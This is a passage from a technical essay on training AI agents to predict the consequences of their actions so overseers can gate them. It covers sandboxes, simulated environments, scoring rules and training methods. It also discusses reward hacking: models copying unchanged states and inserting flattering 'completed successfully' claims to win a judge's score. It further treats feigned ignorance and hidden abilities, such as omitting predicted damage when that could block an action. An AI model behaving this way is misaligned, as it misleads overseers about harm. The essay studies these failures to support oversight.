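Many of an agent's actions are messages, and the effect of a message depends on who reads it. Developers often have a language model play that person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much using a model instead of a person changes the results. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customers in its 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference came from the customer.

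To compare behaviour, the researchers computed how often each group did something, for example wrote a polite turn, and scored the similarity of the two rates $M$ (model) and $H$ (human) as

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

When simulating a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which is a similarity score of 47.6. An overall index from 0 to 100 averages six similarity scores: four for behaviour, one for the agent's success rates and one for customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, and comparing groups of people with each other gave 92.7.

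The simulated customers volunteered their details at the start, stayed polite and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with humans, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role instructions. In a small trial, a prompt telling GPT-5-mini how real customers differ from simulated ones made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

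Simulated customers can make consequence labels too favorable. If the agent sends a vague reply, a simulated customer will tend to supply the missing order number, and the case will be labeled as having moved forward. A real customer might give up. A model trained on such labels would learn that careless messages do little harm.

The study also compared τ-bench's automatic check, which inspects the final database, with the opinions of the participants who played the customers. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. This evidence against the check is weaker than it looks because participants couldn't see the database, so some probably accepted a wrong booking, and because later audits found errors in the tasks of this version of τ-bench. The participants were also mostly English-speaking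 Americans with none of their own money at stake, so real customers may differ from them.

### The sandbox runs the same code

For a large class of effects, a defender of the proposal has a good reply to all this. The delete command in the sandbox is the same program as the one on the real server, so it will do the same thing. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, give a formula that makes the reply precise. They write the next state of a software environment as

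$$s' = \mathcal{T}(s, a; \xi),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the code, $s$ the current state, $a$ the action and $\xi$ whatever else enters while the code runs, such as the reading of the clock. Given these, the result is fixed. If the sandbox has the same code, state and inputs as the real system, the label must be right, and nobody has to validate it statistically.

The reply succeeds for effects that stay inside the copy. A recent snapshot will almost certainly show which files a command removes, which records a database migration alters or whether a program still compiles after an edit. Coding agents' work consists in good part of such actions. For everything else, the reply turns premise 2 into three conditions that developers can check one at a time. The disk-space sandbox fails the condition on state because the job schedule is on another machine. An answer from an outside service is part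 of $\xi$, and a sandbox with no network connection has to use an invented one.

The condition on code fails whenever developers rewrite a system for the sandbox because they can't copy it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports four such failures in its own sandbox, none of which produced an error message:

- A database query in a syntax that the sandbox didn't recognise returned an empty list, so the agent concluded that nobody matched.
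- If the agent misspelled the name of a field in a filter, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned the whole database.
- Every request for a portfolio returned the same plausible figures.
- A broad query always returned the fifty most compliant records, so the agent couldn't reach the ones it was supposed to leave alone, whatever it intended.

The last failure made the agent look safer than it was. No test caught it, and the researchers found it only when they looked for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. They threw out 51 runs in total. Each run came from real code, and its label would have accurately recorded what that code did in the sandbox.

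*MCP-Persona* (2026) describes a useful test for tools rewritten for a sandbox. The test reconstructs the state just before each recorded call to the real tool, loads it into the rewritten tool and compares the two replies. Because the state is the same, any difference must come from the rewritten tool's logic. The test deliberately leaves out errors caused by missing state, so a tool that passes can still give wrong labels in a sandbox that lacks much of the company's data.

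### Labels that a language model writes

Some developers run no software at all. Instead, a language model reads the agent's action and writes what the environment would have returned. The resulting label is itself a prediction, so a model trained on it learns to predict what another model would predict. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent environments, calls environments made of code "symbolic" and those inside a neural network "neural", and notes that methods for evaluating the fidelity of both remain under-researched.

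*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a system that uses a reasoning model to simulate an agent's environment. In one example, an agent asks for a customer's record that the simulator has never seen. According to the simulator's reasoning, the remaining fields "can be filled with plausible data", and it returns an invented home address and date of birth. When Simia trains an agent by reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o4-mini both writes the tools' replies and judges at the end whether the agent succeeded.

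Fine-tuning on simulated runs works surprisingly well for teaching agents to act. It raised a Qwen2.5-32B model's score on τ²-bench, a revised τ-bench, from 36.9 to 58.9. An agent can evidently learn how to look up a customer and change a booking by practicing with invented customers. But it can't learn from invented data, however plausible, what a real customer's record contains or who uses a particular cache.

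*EnvSimBench* checks language models against executed code. In each of 400 samples from 167 environments, a model receives the full state before a tool call and the tool's source code. It must predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. When the call changed nothing, the seven models that Liu, Hui and colleagues tested got the state right at least 97.5% of the time. When it did change something, DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse:

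| Changes caused by the call | Reply exactly right | State exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

In the middle row, at least 68% of the samples combined a correct reply with a wrong state. An agent that read only the replies could not have detected these errors. The test is strict, because the models ran without their reasoning mode and an exact match can depend on values a model may be unable to infer, such as the time of the call. A scoring rule more like *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s would probably give higher scores.

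*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports a more favourable result for simulated websites. A simulator that consulted a language model at every step reached 97.1% state fidelity, measured against a reference execution, using almost 18 model calls per episode. A version that called the model only at selected points and didn't check its output reached 88.2%, and 10.7% of its writes broke a rule that the site's data must obey. The tasks and measures differ too much from those of *EnvSimBench* to compare the numbers directly, but both papers could detect the errors only by comparing the simulations with executed code.

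In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, judges who could see the real observation rated predicted observations on five qualities, and the best model averaged 58.71 out of 100. On web search, where the right answer depends on what is online that day, the best score was 37.82. Factuality was the weakest of the five qualities, below realism, so language models are better at producing a realistic reply from an environment than a correct one.

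Language simulation is still useful for producing rare faults on demand and for simulating colleagues, who can't be copied into a sandbox. But developers who combine it with executed software should mark in each label which effects came from running code and which a model generated.

### How small differences add up

Agents take many actions in a row, and a small difference at each step can grow. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Let $P_h$ and $Q_h$ be the distributions of complete histories after $h$ steps in the sandbox and in reality, with the same agent in both. If the next observation differs by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation after every possible history, then

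$$\text{TV}(P_h, Q_h) \le h\varepsilon.$$

We can show this by pairing the random outcomes of the two runs so that they match as often as possible. As long as the histories are identical, the agent behaves the same way in both runs, and the next observations differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that the runs have differed by step $h$ is therefore at most $h\varepsilon$.

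With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 50 steps, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. We can instead estimate roughly how often the sandbox matches reality over a whole run. If it matches 98% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it matches at every step is $0.98^{5} \approx 0.90$ for five steps and $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$ for fifty.

The steps are not really independent. A missing job schedule causes the same error repeatedly in some runs and never in others, so more than 36% of runs may stay intact while the rest go badly wrong. Many mismatches are also harmless. But an early error about something important tends to persist, which is one reason *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s benchmark, in its text-based domains, samples the first turn of every run before thinning out the samples. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also found that training agents in its simulator worked less well without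 a detailed description of the starting state.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in language models that predict what computer programs will do. Three models chose the correct next screen from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their plans for whole tasks matched the correct procedure in only 50% to 65% of cases, but this rose to between 85% and 95% when the models could consult a tutorial. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to have arisen because the models lacked information about the particular software, not because small errors accumulated. Mei and colleagues instead interpret the lower scores as a weakness over long horizons. All three models are from 2025 or earlier.

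Developers who run real software can avoid most of the accumulation by taking a fresh snapshot of the real system before each action they want to label, so that $h$ is 1. A fresh snapshot doesn't help with delayed effects. To find out what the deletion does overnight, developers have to run the sandbox overnight, and every scheduled job or incoming request in that time could make the sandbox diverge from the real system.

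### High agreement can hide most of the harm

Even when $\varepsilon$ is small, a rare harm may never occur in the sandbox. If an action causes damage 2% of the time in reality and never in the sandbox, the two outcome distributions can still be within 0.02 of each other.

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 do harm in reality. The sandbox registers 8 of those 20 and raises no false alarms.

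| | Sandbox registers harm | Sandbox registers no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| No real harm | 0 | 980 | 980 |

If the model learned to predict every sandbox label correctly, its predictions would match the real outcomes of 988 of the 1,000 actions (98.8%) but miss 12 of the 20 harms. An overseer who allowed every action the model predicted to be harmless would let through 60% of the harms.

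Neither measure in *SimVerity* would reveal the problem here. Verdict Fidelity is 98.8%, and False Clearance Risk is 1.2% (12 out of 992). The 980 harmless actions largely determine both figures. A model that called every action harmless would score 98.0% on Verdict Fidelity. Developers should instead report the share of real harms that the sandbox misses.

More training can't lower this share, because the model's predictions already match every label, and predictions of the other 12 harms would count as false alarms. The 12 also probably follow a pattern. A sandbox that copies one team's disk will register damage only to that disk, so the model would learn to overlook harm to everyone else.

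The share of missed harms is hard to measure because it requires knowing what really happened, and a random sample of 100 actions from the example would contain only about two harmful ones. Developers could restore the state from just before each past incident, repeat the action in the sandbox and check whether the label includes the damage. This needs no new damage, but it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and traced to an action. Zhan and colleagues could test in a real home because they used lights, where failure does no harm, as a stand-in for things like heaters. They then used the measured failures to estimate where else the simulator would be wrong. On a sequence of devices held out from the physical measurements used for the estimate, this beat a cruder estimate in all eleven test sessions, so a modest number of real trials can at least show developers where to look for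 errors. A second sandbox is a less promising check. When Zhan and colleagues ran a second simulator on the same light trials, it agreed with the first in every case that both covered, including those where the camera showed that both were wrong.

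## How models are trained on the labels

According to premise 3, training on the labels yields good predictions, though how well it works depends partly on the training method. Developers can raise the probability that the model outputs the recorded text, reward the model for predictions close to the record, or ask it for probabilities and score those. The methods differ in what they teach, how a model can cheat, and whether they can correct feigned ignorance.

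### Predicting the recorded text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the transcript of a run and $\mathcal{O}$ the positions that hold the environment's replies. The next-token loss on those replies is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.11. Training changes $\theta$ to make the loss smaller. This is the loss that developers use to pretrain language models on ordinary text, applied here to what the software returned.

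In 2025, Meta trained a large model, Code World Model, on recorded actions and observations from Python programs and Docker containers (isolated environments for running software). This approach needs a separate collection of recordings and a separate training stage. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by adding the prediction loss to a terminal agent's existing reinforcement learning.

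They start from GRPO, a common algorithm for that kind of training. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and unit tests give each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes how much better each attempt did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

This number is the attempt's advantage. If the agent wrote $N$ tokens across all its attempts, the loss is

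$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t} \hat{A}_i\big),$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the token's probability now to its probability when the agent wrote it, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to a narrow range around 1. Tokens from above-average attempts become more likely and tokens from below-average attempts less likely, while the clipping limits the size of each change.

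If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. This is common on hard tasks. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time fails all 16 attempts in 44% of groups ($0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$). But the failed attempts still contain file listings, error messages and test results, which show how the terminal responds to commands. ECHO trains on these as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}.$$

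One training step goes like this:

1. The agent attempts the tasks, and the harness saves the transcripts.
2. The model processes each transcript once, which yields a probability for every token in it.
3. The GRPO loss uses the probabilities of the agent's own tokens.
4. The environment loss uses the probabilities of the terminal's output.
5. The program adds the two losses and updates the model.

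GRPO already requires step 2, so ECHO adds almost no computation. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.05, although the paper's appendix lists 0.02 for runs that started from a model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. Much larger weights can make training collapse.

Shrivastava and colleagues exclude from the loss the warnings that the harness puts before the terminal's output when the agent formats a command wrongly. These warnings follow fixed rules, and the model memorized them within about 60 training steps, as their loss per token fell from about 5.6 to under 0.05. The loss on real terminal output levelled off between 0.05 and 0.10, and the model could still learn from that output.

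To test whether the models had learned to predict, Shrivastava and colleagues measured their loss on terminal output from runs by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On 100 held-out tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, the loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.24 to 0.07 for Qwen3-14B. GRPO alone barely changed the loss, so a model can get better at completing tasks without getting better at predicting what its commands will do.

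A loss of 0.07 corresponds to a typical probability of 93% per token ($e^{-0.07}$), up from 75%. At that rate, the probability of the exact text of a 100-token output is only about 0.1%. The loss also averages over all tokens equally, so if one line in a hundred-line log reports a failed job, and the lines are of similar length, that line accounts for only 1% of the tokens in the average.

The effect on how well the models act is less certain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of terminal tasks, the smaller model's success rate rose from 2.70% with GRPO to 5.17% with ECHO, and the larger model's rose from 5.17% to 10.79%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the smaller model's gain could be due to chance, but the larger model's probably is not.

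A more basic limitation for an overseer is that ECHO trains the model to continue a transcript where the terminal would write, but doesn't test whether the model's answers agree with this knowledge when someone asks what a command will do. ECHO also trains the model to predict only what the terminal prints, which for the cache deletion is a blank line. Developers could put the state difference into the transcript instead, but then the agent would see it during training and might come to rely on information it won't have in real use.

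Separate question-and-answer examples avoid both problems. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) train a model on triples of a request, a function call and its result. The model sees the request and the call, and the next-token loss applies to the result. The trained model predicted with 93.6% accuracy whether a call would pass the benchmark's check or produce an error. Always giving the more common answer would have been 71% accurate. Pass or error is a much less detailed label than a state difference, but the same format would work with a list of changed files as the result.

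### Rewarding predictions that come close

Next-token loss penalizes a model for harmless differences in wording, such as predicting "folder removed" when the record says "directory deleted". The record also shows only what happened, so it contains no reasoning for the model to imitate. With reinforcement learning, the model can reason before writing a prediction in its own words, and a program rewards it if the prediction is close enough to the record.

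*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes such a method, called RWML. It uses an embedding model $E$, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between a predicted next state $\hat{s}$ and the actual one $s$ is

$$d(\hat{s}, s) = 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}), E(s)\big),$$

and the reward is 1 if $d$ is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold matters a lot. According to the paper, values above 0.5 encourage generic descriptions, while values below 0.1 come close to demanding an exact match. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the researchers set it to 0.2.

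RWML takes its training data from the model's own runs. A small trial model predicts each next state ten times, and RWML discards most of the examples that are easy for the trial model. RWML then trains the agent on the rest with GRPO.

Measured by the training reward, accuracy on ALFWorld was 16.8% before training and 76.2% afterwards. On τ²-bench, it was 18.9% before and 73.8% afterwards. A model can learn to satisfy a reward without predicting better, so the researchers also had people judge predictions without knowing which model had made them. People accepted a prediction only if it contained everything that mattered for the task. By this standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-bench. This suggests that most of the improvement is real, but that the reward somewhat overstates accuracy.

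One of the paper's examples suggests why. The agent is looking for a knife, and the trained model predicts that the next countertop holds a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop has forks, spoons and bottles, but its only knives are butter knives, which the game treats as a different object. The model predicts most of the objects correctly but is wrong about the one the agent needs.

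Embeddings work even less well for structured replies, because a missing field barely changes the text's overall meaning. For tool replies in τ²-bench, the researchers therefore measured overlapping wording instead. They also replaced the values in database records with their types, so the model had to predict that a reply would contain a customer's name but not which name. This stops the model from memorizing customers, but the 73.8% doesn't reflect whether the model could predict the actual contents of a record.

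For consequence labels, it makes more sense to compare changes directly. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, do this for web pages. After a user action such as a click, a program extracts the items that changed on the page, and the reward is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted changes that happened) with recall (the share of actual changes that the model predicted):

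$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The agent's prediction in the disk-space example scored 0.5 under the overlap rule of Gupta and colleagues. It has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an $F_1$ of 0.67.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on examples, then trained it with the reward. Precision rose from 49.0% to 72.8%, but recall rose only from 56.1% to 64.6%. The model mostly learned to make fewer false claims, and it still missed more than a third of the changes. An overseer worried about unnoticed damage would prefer recall to improve more than precision, and developers could try to achieve this by giving recall more weight in the reward.

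### Three stages and a panel of criteria

Training for *Qwen-AgentWorld* starts with two stages of learning from examples, without any reward, and ends with reinforcement learning. Most of the reward comes from a language model that acts as judge, because the replies range from search results to phone screens and no single program can decide whether a prediction is close enough.

In the first stage, the model is trained with next-token loss on a large collection of recorded interactions, together with texts on subjects such as law and medicine. It learns to predict what tools return without reasoning first. In the second stage, it learns to reason before predicting. For each of 10,250 examples, a general-purpose reasoning model wrote three attempts and a judge chose the best. The Qwen team kept the 7,094 that were good enough to imitate.

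In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, one of which is factuality. The average times five gives a score between 5 and 25. For some examples, a program can also check the prediction, and it awards 25 points if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The team combined the two scores at a ratio of 9 to 1. If we read this as a weighting,

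$$R = 0.9\, R_{\text{judge}} + 0.1\, R_{\text{program}}.$$

The program's check is meant to limit the effect of the judge's mistakes, but it makes up only a tenth of the score, so a wrong prediction can outscore a correct one if the judge rates it highly enough. A wrong prediction that earns full marks from the judge gets $0.9 \times 25 = 22.5$ points, while a correct prediction with an average rating of 4 gets $0.9 \times 20 + 2.5 = 20.5$. When a program can compare labels exactly, as it can for most state differences, developers have little reason to let a judge dominate the score.

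### Copying, flattery and memorization

Most actions change little, and a model can exploit this by predicting that everything stays as it was. Wu and colleagues trained models to predict the next state of text games and reported accuracy separately for actions that change something:

| 1.5-billion-parameter model | State unchanged | State changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% | 0.1% |
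| After imitating examples | 38.9% | 24.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 33.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by almost 45 percentage points on cases where the action changed nothing, but by fewer than 10 on cases where it changed something. The overall accuracy of 63.2% obscures this difference because about three fifths of the test cases involve no change. The last column is more informative for developers who want to know whether a model can foresee consequences.

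*Qwen-AgentWorld* deals with part of the problem by removing phone, browser and desktop turns in which the screen did not change, usually because the system was slow. These turns would teach the model to repeat the previous screen whatever the agent did. The same filter could do harm in a sandbox, where some commands, such as listing a folder, change nothing even when they work. A model that never saw such examples might predict damage from harmless commands. It would be better to keep these examples, check that the software had finished, and report the model's accuracy on them separately.

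The first stage of *Qwen-AgentWorld* also reduces the weight of boilerplate, such as replies that repeat the request. A program compares the words $W_{\text{act}}$ in the action with the words $W_{\text{obs}}$ in the reply:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|W_{\text{act}} \cap W_{\text{obs}}|}{|W_{\text{act}}|}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{|W_{\text{obs}} \setminus W_{\text{act}}|}{|W_{\text{obs}}|}.$$

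If overlap is at least 70% and novelty is below 30%, only 5% of the reply's tokens count towards the loss. The rest remain visible as context for later turns. This rule is sensible for learning what tools print, but it doesn't account for how much an action matters. Suppose a tool receives the words "delete", "path", "shared-cache", "force" and "true", and its reply repeats the last four and adds "deleted". Overlap is 80% and novelty is 20%, so only 5% of the tokens would count, even though the reply confirms an important deletion. The measure has to include the state difference to identify this turn as worth learning from.

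Invalid actions also fill the data with uninformative replies. In ALFWorld, 43.2% of the actions taken by the small model trained with RWML were invalid. When the researchers skipped the step that removes some of the easy examples, the agent's success rate at household tasks fell from 13.0% before any training to 2.9%. Skipping that step did much less harm when the data came from cleaner runs generated by a script. Shrivastava and colleagues had a similar problem when they continued training with the environment loss alone. On harder tasks, they kept only runs in which every tool call was valid, because the model otherwise risked learning mostly about its own malformed commands.

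Using a language model as the judge gives the model being trained another way to score well without predicting accurately. In the RWML experiments, the judge gave full marks to a prediction that named no object and said only that the next observation would describe the countertop's contents or anything special about it. The agent's success rate on ALFWorld was 3.6% with a judge that gave partial credit, compared with 32.6% with the embedding distance. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to put praise into its predictions, such as a claim that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". In response, the team specified for the judge which content had to match exactly, showed it only the final prediction and not the reasoning, and relied on the program's checks.

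This kind of cheating is especially bad for oversight because a reassuring sentence that earns a higher score from a judge in training would also tend to reassure a human overseer.

The Qwen team also tried rewarding predictions for looking like they came from a real environment, but training barely converged. When a prediction is almost identical to the real reply, a judge can only guess which is real, so good predictions are rewarded at random. Even with a perfect judge, this would be a poor reward for consequence labels, because it favours predictions that look realistic over ones that match what actually happened.

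A model trained repeatedly on the same examples can memorize them. The AI company Prime Intellect tested ECHO's loss in two environments and reports in *True Agents Model the World* (2026) that the results depended on what the tools returned. In one environment, the agent searched the web. Performance on held-out questions fell sharply after roughly one pass through the data, which the company attributes to overfitting, since a model can memorize search results. In the other, the agent wrote and ran programs in Forth, an obscure programming language, where working out what a program does is more efficient than memorizing its output. One model showed no overfitting there in more than 38 passes, although another may have overfitted after about ten. These are early results from single runs, and the company says that some of the drops could be random.

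Restoring the same snapshot for every round, as the proposal does, makes memorization easy. A model could learn that deleting a particular cache breaks a particular job without learning to check who uses a folder. Developers can make memorization harder by changing the jobs, owners and file names between rounds.

A reward can also be computed without the record. In *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the model issues a tool call, writes the tool's reply itself and continues from there. The calls and the invented replies receive the same reward, which depends only on whether the task succeeded, not on whether the replies match what real software would have returned. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score across three tests of tool use rose from 28.5 to 32.9. Better performance on tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to predict consequences, even when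 its training includes writing the tool's replies.

### Asking for probabilities

Rewarding the model for matching the record encourages it to predict only the most likely outcome. Suppose deleting a cache breaks another team's job in 30% of the cases that look alike to the model. Predicting "no job breaks" earns the reward 70% of the time, and predicting a broken job earns it 30%. The model therefore gets the most reward on average by never mentioning a broken job, even though an overseer would want to know about a 30% chance of one.

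Developers can ask for a probability instead. Let $q$ be the model's stated probability that a job will break, and let $y$ be 1 if the sandbox recorded a broken job and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score charges the model $(q - y)^2$. If the true chance is $p$, the average cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is smallest when $q = p$. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true chance.

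If the true chance of damage is 0.9 and the model knows it, reporting 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.09. Feigning ignorance by answering 0.5 raises the penalty to 0.25, an increase of 0.16 per question, and claiming that damage is unlikely by answering 0.1 raises it to 0.73. A model that really doesn't know the answer is also penalised, so an overseer can't tell from the score whether a model is ignorant or pretending to be. But training to reduce the penalty still pushes both models towards the better answer.

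Next-token loss is also a proper scoring rule, so its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If a job breaks in 90% of cases and the model gives "breaks" a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. Training with next-token loss directly raises the probability of the correct answer in each record, even if the model would never have given that answer itself, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces.

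If the model answers 0.5 in all 16 attempts, every attempt gets the same score and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't correct the feigned uncertainty, however low the score. If one attempt says 0.9, it will usually score better than the other 15, and training can reinforce it. The same problem arises when the model really can't make the prediction. Before training, Wu and colleagues' small model predicted changed states correctly in 0.08% of cases. Only about 1% of groups of 16 attempts would then contain a correct one, so it made sense to have the model imitate examples first.

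GRPO adds a subtler problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a job breaks in 60% of similar cases, and out of 16 attempts to predict the same recorded outcome, 15 answer 0.6 and one answers 1.0. The confident answer scores better than the others if the job breaks and worse if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the loss is larger than the gain, which discourages overconfidence. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them the same size, an advantage of about 3.9 in either direction. Since the job breaks more often than not, training would favour the confident answer on average and push the model towards false certainty, even though that answer has an expected Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the 0.6 answer (lower is better). Xu and colleagues avoid this in their own method by subtracting the group's mean without dividing.

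Developers should probably begin with next-token loss on the records, then use scored probabilities once the model gives good answers some of the time. They also have to choose the questions carefully, because if the questions only cover whether jobs will break, training won't reward the model for mentioning that a deletion also removes the only copy of a file.

### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

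If accuracy rises during training, the model may have learned something new, or training may have brought out an ability it already had. An overseer needs to know which, because a model that could already predict damage but didn't may be holding back on other tasks too.

If a single correct demonstration restores a model's good performance, the model almost certainly had the ability already, because one example contains too little information to teach a general skill. This happened with the password-locked models of Taylor and colleagues. But a model that improves this quickly wasn't necessarily hiding the ability on purpose. It may have misunderstood the question, used the wrong format or answered without reasoning first.

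A model can also learn some new things quickly. The model in ECHO memorized the harness's warnings, which were new to it, in about 60 steps. A fast gain suggests a hidden ability only if the new behavior is too varied to memorize and too complex to learn from the examples.

To test how much of the improvement came from learning the output format, the RWML researchers trained a second model on the same data for the same time, but rewarded it only for well-formed output. Its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 13.0% to 15.1%, compared with 32.6% for the full method. Format and exposure to the task therefore explain little of the improvement in acting. The comparison doesn't include the second model's prediction accuracy, so some of the gain in prediction could still come from learning what kind of answer the researchers wanted. It also can't show whether the full method's reward taught the model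 something new or brought out knowledge it already had.

Guo and colleagues found a case where training seems to have taught a new ability rather than brought out an existing one. One model had first trained on many recorded results of function calls, and another had not. The second model then went through 600 steps of reinforcement learning with an added next-token loss on results, but it still predicted worse than the first model had before any reinforcement learning. If the second model had already had the ability, 600 steps of correct answers would probably have been enough to bring it out. Prime Intellect, by contrast, suggests that models acquire most of their skills in pretraining and that later training mainly expresses and combines them. Both can be true, since a model may learn in pretraining how deletion works but not which messages a particular benchmark returns.

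Slow improvement also doesn't rule out concealment, because under reinforcement learning a model that never gives the better answer improves slowly or not at all, whether it is withholding that answer or is unable to produce it.

Developers can get a clearer answer by controlling what the model can know. They can assign the cache to a random team in each new sandbox and let the agent read the configuration file that names the team in only half of them. If a model names the right team more often than chance without the file, information is leaking. A model that is given the file and names the team correctly after two or three examples probably already knew how to read such files. To test whether it was hiding this ability, developers can compare its answers before training when a prediction of damage would block its action and when nothing depends on the answer. If it omits the other team's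 job more often when the prediction could block its action, missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

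## When the model that predicts also chooses the action

Premise 3 also covers predictions about the model's own actions. The agent in the disk-space example chooses the action whose effects it predicts, whereas a weather forecaster cannot affect whether it rains. This choice affects which labels developers can collect and which behaviour training encourages.

### Three questions and one sum

An overseer might want to know what deleting the cache will do, what the agent will do when someone tells it to free disk space, or what will happen to the server if the agent works on the task alone. The answers are connected. Let $e$ be an effect, such as the loss of another team's files. Then

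$$P(e \mid h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, P(e \mid h, a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the chance that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, and $P(e \mid h, a)$ is the chance that this action causes $e$. With some invented numbers:

| Action | Chance that the agent takes it | Chance that it destroys the files | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cache | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Compress old logs | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
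| Ask the other teams | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The total risk is 9.8%. Suppose the agent knows the effects of all three actions perfectly but believes it would delete the cache only 1% of the time and compress the logs 89% of the time. It would estimate the risk at about 1.8%.

A gate avoids most of this problem. The agent commits to one action before reaching the gate, so $\pi$ is 1 for that action and the sum has a single term. Knowing what the agent tends to do matters mainly when the overseer is deciding whether to let it work without a gate.

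An action's delayed effects are hard to separate from the effects of the agent's later actions. If an agent deletes files from a server, then notices they are missing and restores them from a backup before the next day's state is recorded, the label will show no loss. To measure the effects of the deletion alone, developers have to stop the agent after that action.

A label for an action's effects remains correct after a training update, because a delete command does the same thing whatever the model's weights are. A record of which action the model chose can become outdated, because the updated model may choose differently.

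### Only the actions that the model tries

ECHO adds a prediction loss to a terminal agent's reinforcement learning and takes every prediction target from the current model's own runs. Shrivastava and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an improving agent reaches new states and so has new things to predict. Training on the model's own runs also suits a gate, which will mostly need predictions about the kinds of actions that the agent proposes.

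However, an action that the agent takes once in 1,000 runs yields only about one label in all those runs, and the most damaging actions may well be among the rare ones. Successful training makes damaging actions rarer still. Once the agent has learned not to delete shared folders, it stops producing data on what happens when someone does. The gate adds another difficulty, because when it blocks the agent's preferred action, the agent proposes one it has tried less often.

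Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* that a model trained on expert demonstrations never sees what the other available actions would have done. They therefore have the model propose several alternatives to the expert's action at each state. They run each alternative in the environment and train the model to predict the resulting state, using next-token loss. On a flight-booking site, for example, the model might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message. This can produce up to ten times as much data as the demonstrations. In eight environments, agents that trained on this data before imitating the expert completed more tasks than agents that only imitated. This is stronger evidence that the training improves how agents act than that it improves their predictions. Because the model itself proposes the alternatives, the data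 still lacks outcomes for any alternative it never proposes.

### Several actions from one snapshot

A sandbox can show what would have happened if the model had chosen a different action. The developers restore the same snapshot before each of three runs, then delete the cache in the first, compress the logs in the second, and move the cache to another disk in the third. Any difference between the three labels comes from the action, apart from the variation between repeated runs of the same action.

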